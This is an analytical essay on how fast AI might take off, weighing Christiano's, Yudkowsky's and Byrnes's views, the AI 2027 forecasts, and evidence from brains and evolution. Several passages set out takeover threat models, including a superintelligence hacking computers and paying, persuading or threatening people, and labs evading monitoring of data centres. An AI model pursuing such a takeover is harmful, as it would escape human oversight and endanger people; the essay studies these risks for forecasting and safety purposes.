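Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. When a result is that valuable, many people try to get part of it early, which leaves few large, easy gains for latecomers. The argument is much weaker for a technology that hardly anyone is trying to build.

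He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so even his "slow" takeoff would feel very fast to people living through it.

A comment beneath *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, estimates where the boundary lies. If AI can fully replace human workers, total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year, the total is 2 when AI output reaches 1, and 1 + 3 = 4 a year later, which is the first doubling within a year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output would take it past double.

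If AI output grew fivefold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only a third as much as people did. The economy would have grown by about a third over the four years before that, so this would be a fast takeoff. The commenter expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of their separate outputs, which would slow takeoff.

Christiano is a gradualist mainly in comparison with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. The later comment raises it from 30% to 40–50%, but places nearly all of that on cases close to the boundary and less than 10% on the most abrupt scenarios.

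### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued about it with Christiano. He accepted that a worse version nearly always comes first, but not that it would have nearly the same impact. He argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights won't necessarily have 95% of the ability of one built with all 20. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The worse version may also come only slightly earlier. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, physicists had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one.

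Yudkowsky's main objection was to the idea that a competitive market would leave no large gains unclaimed. Investors can only compete for an opportunity they know about, and nobody can put a price on an insight before someone has had it. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something people could find out but hardly anyone has. If the route to powerful AI is a secret, one project could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, however much money is going into the rest of AI. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research.

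Yudkowsky thought regulation would make the market even less informative. A new AI might be able to drive a car perfectly, but governments would take years to approve it. The most advanced prototypes could then be far ahead of anything on sale, and the last version before a takeoff might never have earned much money.

Christiano agreed that a single missing trick can keep an AI system from working at all. Yudkowsky's example was batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a manageable range. But Christiano thought this happened to individual projects and not to the best systems in a field, because the people who build those have already made the easy improvements. He also read the Wright brothers' story differently, arguing that few people were working on aircraft because the first ones were worth so little. Engineers had to improve them a great deal before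 they mattered, and by then there was an industry.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo in the same way. Yudkowsky said that it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go. No other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was trying to build anything like it. Christiano thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress and came when a large laboratory took over a field that a single programmer had led. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone could build a world-changing AI, which would prevent anyone from getting ahead like this again. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

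AlphaGo's hardware supports Christiano's reading to some extent. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that the largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any previously reported Go program. Part of AlphaGo's jump over earlier programs such as CrazyStone therefore came from spending on much more computing power. But this also supports Yudkowsky's reading, because the chips and the game were available to everyone and only one company had decided that Go was worth the money.

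### What the exchange left open

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on, such as the income from Codex, an AI coding assistant that OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected it to rise quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky was prepared to bet on almost any other outcome, and said he wouldn't be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two years. They also discussed whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, but they didn't settle the terms of a bet.

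Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet because Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction is about what happens once someone finds the core of general intelligence, and he expected the world to end soon afterwards. His theory allows nearly anything before that point. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky therefore shouldn't say GPT-3 or AlphaGo had proved him right. This is a fair objection to how Yudkowsky used those examples, though a theory that makes few early predictions can still be true.

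In a follow-up discussion later that month, Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, said he thought the history of other technologies was nearly irrelevant. He argued that the power of the first general AI depends on how minds work, just as the power of the first nuclear bomb depended on physics, and that the history of the telescope is evidence about neither. He compared relying on such history to standing in a bookshop and doubting you'll find a book there because most shops don't sell any.

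Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if new discoveries very rarely have a large immediate impact in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. If one technology in 20 had been an exception, he would start from a 5% chance that AI is one too, and change his mind if someone showed him how AI differs from the other 19. Nuclear bombs did differ, because they relied on new physics. Shah couldn't see a similar difference between the human brain and an ordinary neural network, but Bensinger and Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was one. We can't tell who is right from competition between companies, so the argument came back to whether there is a simple core.

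### Why a ceiling could come quickly

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that improvements to a method must run out on fixed hardware, because a chip can't spend more than 100% of its time on useful arithmetic and a computer can't store a number in less than one bit. Engineers who start with a careless first version may speed it up a lot, but they can't keep multiplying those gains year after year. This argument is convincing for the engineering around a learning algorithm, but nobody knows where the limit is for the algorithm itself.

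The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition is an awkward case for the quick-ceiling view, because it built up over seven years. A defender could say that researchers switched to new kinds of network, each a new method with its own ceiling, but if every good idea counts as a new method, the view can't be wrong. Byrnes makes an exception only for paradigm shifts, and a better network for sorting photographs doesn't seem to be one. He says that the results of other case studies, including one on image recognition, might differ from those for language models, but that he hasn't checked.

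*Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) reports the opinion of an unnamed researcher at a large industry laboratory, who believed that hardware and data were almost the only things holding progress back. This researcher thought that if people in the mid-1950s had had the hardware and data of 2017, they would have reached roughly the AI of 2017 within ten to twenty years. Researchers knew about backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust the numbers in a many-layered network, for decades before they had computers fast enough to make it useful. Even on the researcher's estimate, though, a whole field would have had to work for ten to twenty years to reach what its hardware and data allowed.

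The best-known statement about computing power is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. This history counts against Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc. But Sutton compared kinds of method and didn't measure how much work it took to make the winning ones perform well, so the essay is consistent with the many-improvements view.

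### From a quick ceiling to gradual or sudden progress

If people are always close to the best that their hardware and data allow, AI improves about as fast as the hardware and data do. Chips improve fairly steadily and are expensive, so on this version of the view, progress is gradual and nobody can get far ahead by being clever.

The same assumption can also lead to a sudden jump. Suppose a new method could eventually do a thousand times more with existing chips than the old one. If people got close to that limit within a year or two, nearly all of the gain would arrive in that time instead of being spread over decades of small improvements. Byrnes expects the faster outcome. He adds that a method that needs little computing power would let researchers run experiments much faster than they can with language models.

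How quickly a new method brings benefits depends on whether the hardware or the method comes first. Backpropagation came long before computers that could use it well, so its benefits arrived gradually as computers improved. A method discovered now could run on the enormous number of chips that companies have already bought for language models. But if early versions are as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, progress would still be fairly gradual.

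Amodei describes a small example of a new method arriving when the hardware was already there. In 2024 companies began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason step by step. They were spending so little on this training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. These early gains were quick and cheap, as the quick-ceiling view would suggest, but a competitor soon had them too. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September, and by January, about four months later, DeepSeek had a model with results similar to o1's. Amodei expected further gains to cost far more, with companies soon spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage, so the first few months were far from the ceiling.

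### Does Christiano hold the quick-ceiling view?

Byrnes bases the attribution on something Christiano wrote in 2018 in answer to *Brains and backprop*, which had asked whether human-level AI would require entirely new learning algorithms or just a lot of improvement to existing ones and their hardware. Christiano imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the hardware, software tools, data and other technology of 2017, except the AI. He found it plausible that 20 of them could nearly match the state of the art in three years, both in reinforcement learning and in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). That would be 60 person-years of work to cover most of the field's progress over 27 years.

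This does sound like the quick-ceiling view. Christiano thought the students would come up with the most important tricks, partly because he had independently thought of two well-known algorithms while writing about AI safety. One was the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says that Christiano goes further than he does, because Christiano makes no exception for new paradigms that are hard to discover.

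But the students only have to match the methods of 2017, which may have been far from the best possible. Even if those methods wasted 99.9% of the computing power, the students could still match them in three years. Christiano also didn't expect a complete match, but thought the students would probably get "within a few years" of the best results. At the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured, being three years behind means using nearly five times as much computation. He was less confident about students from the 1970s, who would have had fewer of the basic ideas.

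Christiano said the main question was whether there were "way too many small things to figure out", rather than whether there were big insights. The person he was answering became more inclined to think that intelligence means getting many small things right. Byrnes drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comment.

In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that the more people have explored an area, the more work it will take to do much better. He also suggested measuring progress by how fast the computation needed for a task falls. This measure wouldn't be very informative if people reached the ceiling almost at once.

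Together, these remarks suggest that Christiano thinks capable people find the easy gains quickly and that later gains are steady and take a lot of work. The first idea fits the quick-ceiling view and the second is closer to the many-improvements view, so Byrnes was right to be vague about the association. Christiano and Byrnes also expect very different takeoffs, even though Byrnes borrows part of Christiano's reasoning. Christiano thinks many companies will already have used up the easy gains along whatever route leads to powerful AI, whereas Byrnes thinks almost nobody will have been working on that route.

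### Many deep ideas that nobody has found

Another reason to expect slow progress is that the important ideas are numerous and hard to find. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that a very strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas" and that people have few of them, none very impressive. Evolution found its ideas by varying many aspects of the brain over a very long time and testing each design by how good a mind grew from it over a lifetime of experience. Such ideas differ from the efficiency gains that Amodei describes, because repeatedly making a system 1.2 times more efficient may never supply an idea it lacks.

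Benson-Tilsen is most interested in whether a system can come up with ideas for itself, even if others have had them before. He calls this having ideas "originarily". A child, for example, mostly works out alone what a chair is, and then learns the word for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models don't come up with ideas this way. As evidence, he says that they do poorly on truly novel tasks, need much more data than people, and do far less with their knowledge than a person could.

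Abram Demski, the AI researcher on the other side of the dialogue, gave a probability of around 50% that rapidly self-improving general intelligence would arrive by 2029. He first argued from the trend in language models. He compared the writing of GPT-1 in 2018 to that of an elementary-school pupil, and put Claude 3 Opus in 2024 at about the level of a graduate student. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

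His second argument was that developers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that only imitates text can't get beyond what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with answers that a computer can check raises it again, because the model can try many lines of reasoning and learn from those that succeed. Demski counted the last two as major changes, the first arriving with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the second with reasoning models in September 2024, and he expected more.

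He also questioned whether models fundamentally need so much data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers try to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and going over the same text more times, they have reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 is weak by later standards, so most of the gap remains, but the result suggests that developers used so much data partly because they had it.

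Mateusz, an audience member at a live version of the debate, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that anyone named, but he should expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that this is a good argument about AI safety, where the first mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone. But researchers trying to make AI more capable, he said, can fail and try again as often as they like. They also don't have to fix everything themselves, since an AI good enough at AI research could take over the work.

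Because researchers can retry without limit, they can manage without a complete theory of intelligence, but this doesn't determine how long they will need. Demski's two changes came 22 months apart. If 20 more are needed and they keep arriving at that rate, the last will come in about 37 years. If only three are needed, it will take five or six years. AI that does much of the research could shorten either period a lot. Neither side estimates how many ideas are missing, though most of their disagreement about dates depends on that number.

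Part of Benson-Tilsen's evidence is now out of date. Demski agreed at the time that language models were bad at proving new theorems and that their proofs tended to contain a hidden but basic logical error. Models have since proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and computers have checked the proofs step by step. So it is hard to argue now that models do poorly on novel problems in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen could still reply that mathematics is unusual because a model can check its own attempts, and that the missing ideas matter more in fields where it can't.

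## What each view predicts about the pace of AI progress

A rough formula turns the views into forecasts:

time = remaining work / (workers × speed)

Work is in person-years, and an ordinary human researcher has a speed of 1. Suppose that thirty person-years of work remain, the top of Byrnes's estimate. Ten people would finish it in 3 years. If two million person-years remain, ten thousand people would need 200 years. But if AI supplies the labour of a million people, the same two million person-years take 2 years. (The figures for the larger project are only an illustration.)

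As in Bostrom's formula, a fast takeoff can happen because little work remains (the simple-core view) or because the supply of labour is very large (the many-improvements view). On the quick-ceiling view, adding labour soon stops helping. If some ability needs eight times today's computing power even with the best possible algorithms, and the available computing power doubles every year, that ability is three years away however many people work on the problem.

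### What the formula leaves out

A team can't study the result of a training run before the run ends, however many people it hires. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go from a blank start to adult human ability in perhaps a couple of weeks, because chips are fast and many copies can learn in parallel. He thinks developers would make training this fast early on, since nobody would choose a year-long run over a few months of engineering and a much shorter run. At two weeks each, a hundred runs in a row would still take nearly four years, so his two-year limit assumes that developers won't need many full-length runs one after another.

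The formula also ignores computing power. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagined an AI company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. The chips are no faster, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. They estimated that this shortage would cut the pace to about 22% of the full speedup, so research would go about 7 times faster instead of 30. They had little evidence for this number. The median estimate from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computing power, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth.

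Some critics argue that the slowest part of research sets a hard limit on how much AI can speed it up. If a tenth of researchers' time goes to work AI can't speed up, research can go at most ten times faster, even if everything else becomes instant. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if the researchers keep doing the same experiments. An AI that chose experiments twice as informative would need half as many, halving the time spent on the slow part. The reply is sound, but the size of the gain depends on how much better than people an AI can get at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured.

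### The AI Futures Project's route

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Byrnes contrasts with his own view, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and has superintelligence nine months later. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help and how much the AI available by then would speed up work on algorithms.

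| Stage | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Years to the next stage with human researchers only | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | – | December 2027 |

The human-only times add up to 118 years. With the speed-ups, the median forecast for the whole progression was about one year, assuming the computing power for training doesn't grow.

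The figure of 19 years depends heavily on guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that it takes 10 years of human work to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at the company, and 5 more to match the best one. That second step multiplies the total work by 1.5. They defined the next step as twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 19. If they had guessed 10 years instead of 5 for matching the best researcher, the answer would have been 60. Their estimate for the last step is 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. They later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

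Byrnes's statement that this path takes millions of person-years is right if AI labour counts. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher in September 2027 at about 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to 15 million people. They would do nearly 4 million person-years of work in the three months before superintelligence.

But most of that labour achieves little. OpenBrain has about 3,000 people, so it has at least 5,000 times as much research labour as before, but its algorithms improve only 50 times faster because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Byrnes's 0–30 person-years refer to ordinary human work, so it is fairer to compare them with 118 years of work by 3,000 people, or about 350,000 person-years. This is probably too high, since not everyone at the company does research. Even so, the figure is more than 10,000 times Byrnes's upper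 estimate, so the correction hardly narrows the disagreement.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts had moved only slightly earlier by August 2026, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways of estimating the date.

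The large change in forecasts came in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

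Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways. Most of their simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. But even in the model's most aggressive version, fewer than 4% of simulated futures had reached that speed-up by November 2026. The group hasn't settled on an explanation, and a model that fit the present so poorly isn't a strong guide to the next year. The simpler extrapolations are more convincing here, though they depend on recent trends continuing.

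METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The simple formula omits bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the forecast that matters most. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

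Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2018, has also become much more alarmed. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. This is consistent with his old argument, since even his "slow" takeoff was fast by ordinary standards.

The November evidence is about the amount and speed of research labour, which is the bottom half of the formula. It makes a fast takeoff through language models more likely, but it isn't evidence that a simple core exists or that a new method would need little work.

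### How much warning people would get

Byrnes expects the new method to stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence. He doubts that its developers would release it even once it became impressive. Chips would be a minor expense, so the developers wouldn't need early revenue, and engineers preparing the current version for customers could be building a much better one instead. Superintelligence might then arrive while the developers were still testing it, in a world much like today's.

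*AI 2027* describes plenty of warning signs. AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers in 2026, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. The President gets briefings on the new models in 2027. But OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, and only a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies outside the company know what its January model can do. The public first gets an AI better than a typical OpenBrain employee in July, five months before superintelligence. So a long series of improvements may not give the public much warning if AI makes most of them inside a company.

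On the quick-ceiling view, outsiders could learn a good deal about the pace of AI progress by counting chips and data centres, as long as the method stays the same. But if someone finds a new method that runs well on existing chips, AI may improve without any construction for outsiders to observe.

### Who could build it, and how far ahead they would be

Byrnes thinks that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. He expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, data-centre chips from a few years ago that are cheap to rent and nearly impossible to track. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, only a handful of companies can compete. By August 2027, OpenBrain owns 20% of the world's computing power for AI, and all of China has 10%.

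Byrnes also expects the first superintelligence to be able to overpower everyone else, even though thousands of capable groups would normally keep one another in check, because it would improve so quickly. An AI that goes from useless to far beyond human ability within two years would find a huge number of opportunities that nobody has taken, such as poorly protected computers and ways to make money, and could use some of them to take more. He thinks this would happen even if progress came in three or five stages, because at least one stage would be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

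A commenter on the essay objected that a superintelligence would still need factories, chips and supply lines, and that developing technology to remove that need would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence could hack into computers within days or weeks and then pay, persuade or threaten people to act for it. They disagree more about the physical world than about algorithms, so someone could fully accept the simple-core view and still expect the leader's advantage to take a year or more to become decisive.

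In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals start only three to nine months behind, but the gap grows. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 25, while the AI of its Chinese rival, which is two months behind, speeds it up by a factor of 10. Each month, OpenBrain makes 25 ordinary months of algorithmic progress and the rival makes 10, so the lead grows by 15 ordinary months.

A ceiling would stop this. If human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, an AI working a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days. Everyone else could then catch up, and the company with the most hardware would be ahead. The quick-ceiling view therefore predicts smaller leads from clever ideas than the other two views do, unless the leader can do something irreversible in those weeks.

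### Limits on computing power

If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could be enough, limits on computing power would barely slow the new method. If early versions need 1,000 times more computation than a brain, as Greenblatt suggested, limits would slow it for as long as that inefficiency lasted. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's real strength is moving information among its many connections, which one or two chips do badly even when their arithmetic is fast. If so, limits would matter more than we would estimate by counting operations.

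In the AI Futures Project's scenario, limits slow progress but don't stop it. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times faster than normal while its supply of chips grows at the usual rate. Each normally contributes about half of AI progress, so overall progress is about five times faster. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* applies the same arithmetic to a fixed supply of chips, since better researchers can get more out of the chips they have. On the quick-ceiling view, gains from better algorithms soon run out, after which AI can improve little without more chips.

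### What governments and companies could do

Byrnes wants researchers to work on the safety of brain-like AI now, while the method is still obscure. He thinks knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only a little, and that regulating people who publish small experiments online is hopeless. A deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead and keep its algorithm secret, and he expects such a slowdown to gain months at best. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their alternatives as safer.

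Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause or slow development together, followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement is at least possible to enforce if powerful AI needs a few enormous data centres. They add that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe.

The views also differ on whether AI can help make its successors safe. If progress is gradual, researchers can test a series of weaker systems and use them for safety research. Byrnes thinks that by the time the new kind of AI he expects could contribute to that research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, which he considers the much simpler task at that stage.

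Most of this advice is compatible. Companies can slow down large training runs while researchers study brain-like AI, and neither measure depends on knowing which view is right. But controlling data centres wouldn't protect against a method that doesn't need them. On timing, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

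### Counting the missing insights

Another way to forecast is to guess how many big ideas are missing and how often such ideas arrive. Yudkowsky guesses that "zero to two" breakthroughs the size of the transformer are missing, and the forecast depends heavily on whether the number is zero or one.

If developers already have every large idea they need, each new model would be somewhat more capable and independent than the last. The progress could happen within months, but it would be continuous and would require an industrial effort that governments can see.

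If AI lacks only one idea, someone may add it to a model that already knows more than any person and works much faster. The first AI able to do a scientist's whole job could then surpass human scientists almost at once, even with a crude version of the idea. The decisive event would be one researcher's insight, which nobody can monitor the way they can monitor a data centre.

This argument has two weak points. The first version of the idea may add little because it works poorly, as Greenblatt expects of early brain-like systems. The idea also has to work as an addition to language models, but Byrnes expects it to replace them.

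It is also hard to predict dates from the number of missing ideas. Suppose that ideas of this size arrive at random, once every five years on average. If one is missing, the chance that it arrives in the next year is about 18%. That chance is the same after ten years of waiting, so a long wait doesn't mean the idea is close. It is also unclear what counts as one idea. For example, researchers had already used self-attention, the transformer's main mechanism, before the 2017 paper that made the design famous.

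The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends, which doesn't require estimating how many big ideas are still missing. This works if none are missing, or if researchers keep finding the necessary ideas about as often as they did during the period the trend covers.

### What would favour each view

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple core | A small team with few chips overtakes language models within a year or two of its method's first impressive results | A new method does impressive work for many years while thousands of people improve it |
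| Many improvements | Gains on the same hardware and data continue for years, and no single change accounts for most of them | One or two changes account for nearly all the gains |
| Quick ceiling | Gains on the same hardware and data fade soon after a method appears, and return when the hardware or data improve | Researchers still find large savings on the same hardware and data a decade later |

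AI that does research could show which of the last two views is right much sooner than human work would. If companies use it to multiply their research labour many times over and the gains on existing chips run out within weeks, algorithms were already close to their limit, whereas continued gains would mean that many improvements were still to be found. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the gains, so the test is fair only if researchers have enough to try out their ideas.

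The simple-core view is harder to test in advance, because it predicts that almost nothing will be visible until shortly before superintelligence arrives. Byrnes expects years without a breakthrough, but people would see the same thing if there were no simple core to find. His belief that language models will never reach superintelligence is easier to check, and he wrote in 2025 that people would probably find out "quite soon".

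## What brains and evolution show

Nobody has built the machine that the simple-core view predicts, so the main evidence for the view is the human brain. This evidence includes the small size of the genome and the uniformity of the cortex. Byrnes adds that evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence comes to 6.4 billion bits, or 800 MB. Yudkowsky used a similar figure, 750 MB, in a 2011 debate reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He thought at least 90% of it was junk, meaning DNA that does nothing for the body. That would leave at most 75 MB for everything from the liver to the brain.

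The junk estimate led to a long argument in the comments on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a 2012 introduction that grew out of the same debate. Biologists identify junk partly by looking for DNA that changes freely over evolutionary time, since natural selection tends to remove changes to DNA that matters. But one commenter described an exception. When researchers deleted a stretch of zebrafish DNA, the fish developed badly. Inserting the human counterpart fixed the defect, although the two sequences were almost completely different. So this method may overestimate the share of junk.

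This dispute hardly affects the argument, because even 800 MB is far too little to describe an adult brain connection by connection. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* puts the brain at roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would fill about 460 million MB, more than half a million genomes. A genome can specify each connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but the human genome can only hold rules for growing the brain, often by repeating one pattern many times, and for changing the connections with experience.

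The genome therefore limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but not what the brain learns. A person's knowledge of French, for example, comes from other people and is stored in synapses.

The limit is also loose. As text, 75 MB would fill about 150 long books. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the part that codes for the brain at 1 MB, or two books, but gave no derivation and added that short code isn't necessarily readable. Yudkowsky started from the 750 MB and guessed in the same debate that the brain probably involves 1,000 deep mathematical insights. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* rejects his inference, but the genome doesn't rule his number out, since 1,000 insights at a page each would take up about 3 MB. The small genome is good evidence that the brain doesn't need millions of separately designed parts, but it doesn't show whether the brain needs one insight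 or several hundred.

### Is the cortex one learning algorithm?

Byrnes describes the cortex as some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. If the units all run roughly the same learning algorithm, engineers won't have to work out separate algorithms for vision, speech and planning.

The best-known evidence for this comes from ferrets. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a study from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as with normal visual cortex. People can adapt in a similar way. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and when Thaler and colleagues scanned their brains, the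 echoes mostly activated what is usually visual cortex.

The same article mentions that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when researchers train them on suitable sensory data. Finding those features in the cortex therefore can't show which algorithm it uses, or whether it uses only one, so the article is wrong to call this result a computational proof that the cortex uses one algorithm.

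Evidence against a uniform cortex comes largely from brain damage, which can remove very specific abilities. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's story of a patient who could describe a glove as a continuous surface with five "outpouchings" but could not tell what it was until he happened to put it on. People with damage to Broca's area struggle to produce words but seem to understand them. People with damage to Wernicke's area often speak fluent, grammatical sentences that make no sense. These areas are in the same places in nearly everyone, and the article concludes that they probably contain specialised and fairly complicated wiring.

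But a uniform cortex could produce the same pattern. Nerves from the eyes always reach the same place, so a general-purpose learner would end up with a visual area there, and damage to that area would destroy what it had learned. The ferret experiment supports this explanation.

A 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues is a harder case for the view that the cortex is uniform. Using electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, they found a neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and also to her written name. The patient must have learned this, but such cells don't occur everywhere in the brain, so *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* argues that the region where they occur must be specially suited to that kind of learning. Someone who believes in a uniform cortex can answer that the region receives information that other areas have already processed.

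The brain also has several learning systems outside the cortex. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* claimed that the cortex can't learn conditioned responses and that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns them instead. Another replied that it depends on the response. An animal needs its cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that is followed by a puff of air. If there is a pause between the tone and the puff, it also needs its hippocampus, which is important for memory, and part of its prefrontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala. So even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't be the brain's whole algorithm, though Byrnes thinks AI researchers already know what they need from the other parts.

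There is fairly strong evidence that much of the cortex can learn several different jobs, but weaker evidence that it runs exactly the same algorithm everywhere. One reason is that the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, which could be due to crude surgery or to real differences between the areas. The number of areas doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky first cited the cortex's 52 areas as evidence of complexity, but by 2011 he was citing them as a sign that the brain "doesn't really look all that complicated".

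### From chimpanzees to people

The human brain shares most of its structure with the chimpanzee brain. It is about four times as large, by Yudkowsky's figure, and has a larger prefrontal cortex, but it has no major new parts. These changes happened in only around five million years, so it seems unlikely that evolution added much new machinery.

Yudkowsky gives a formula that can be used to estimate how much could have changed in five million years. A new gene variant that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. Five million years is 250,000 generations of 20 years each, so if each change became useful only after the previous one had spread,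 there was time for about 285 changes in a row. With an advantage of 1%, there was time for about 95.

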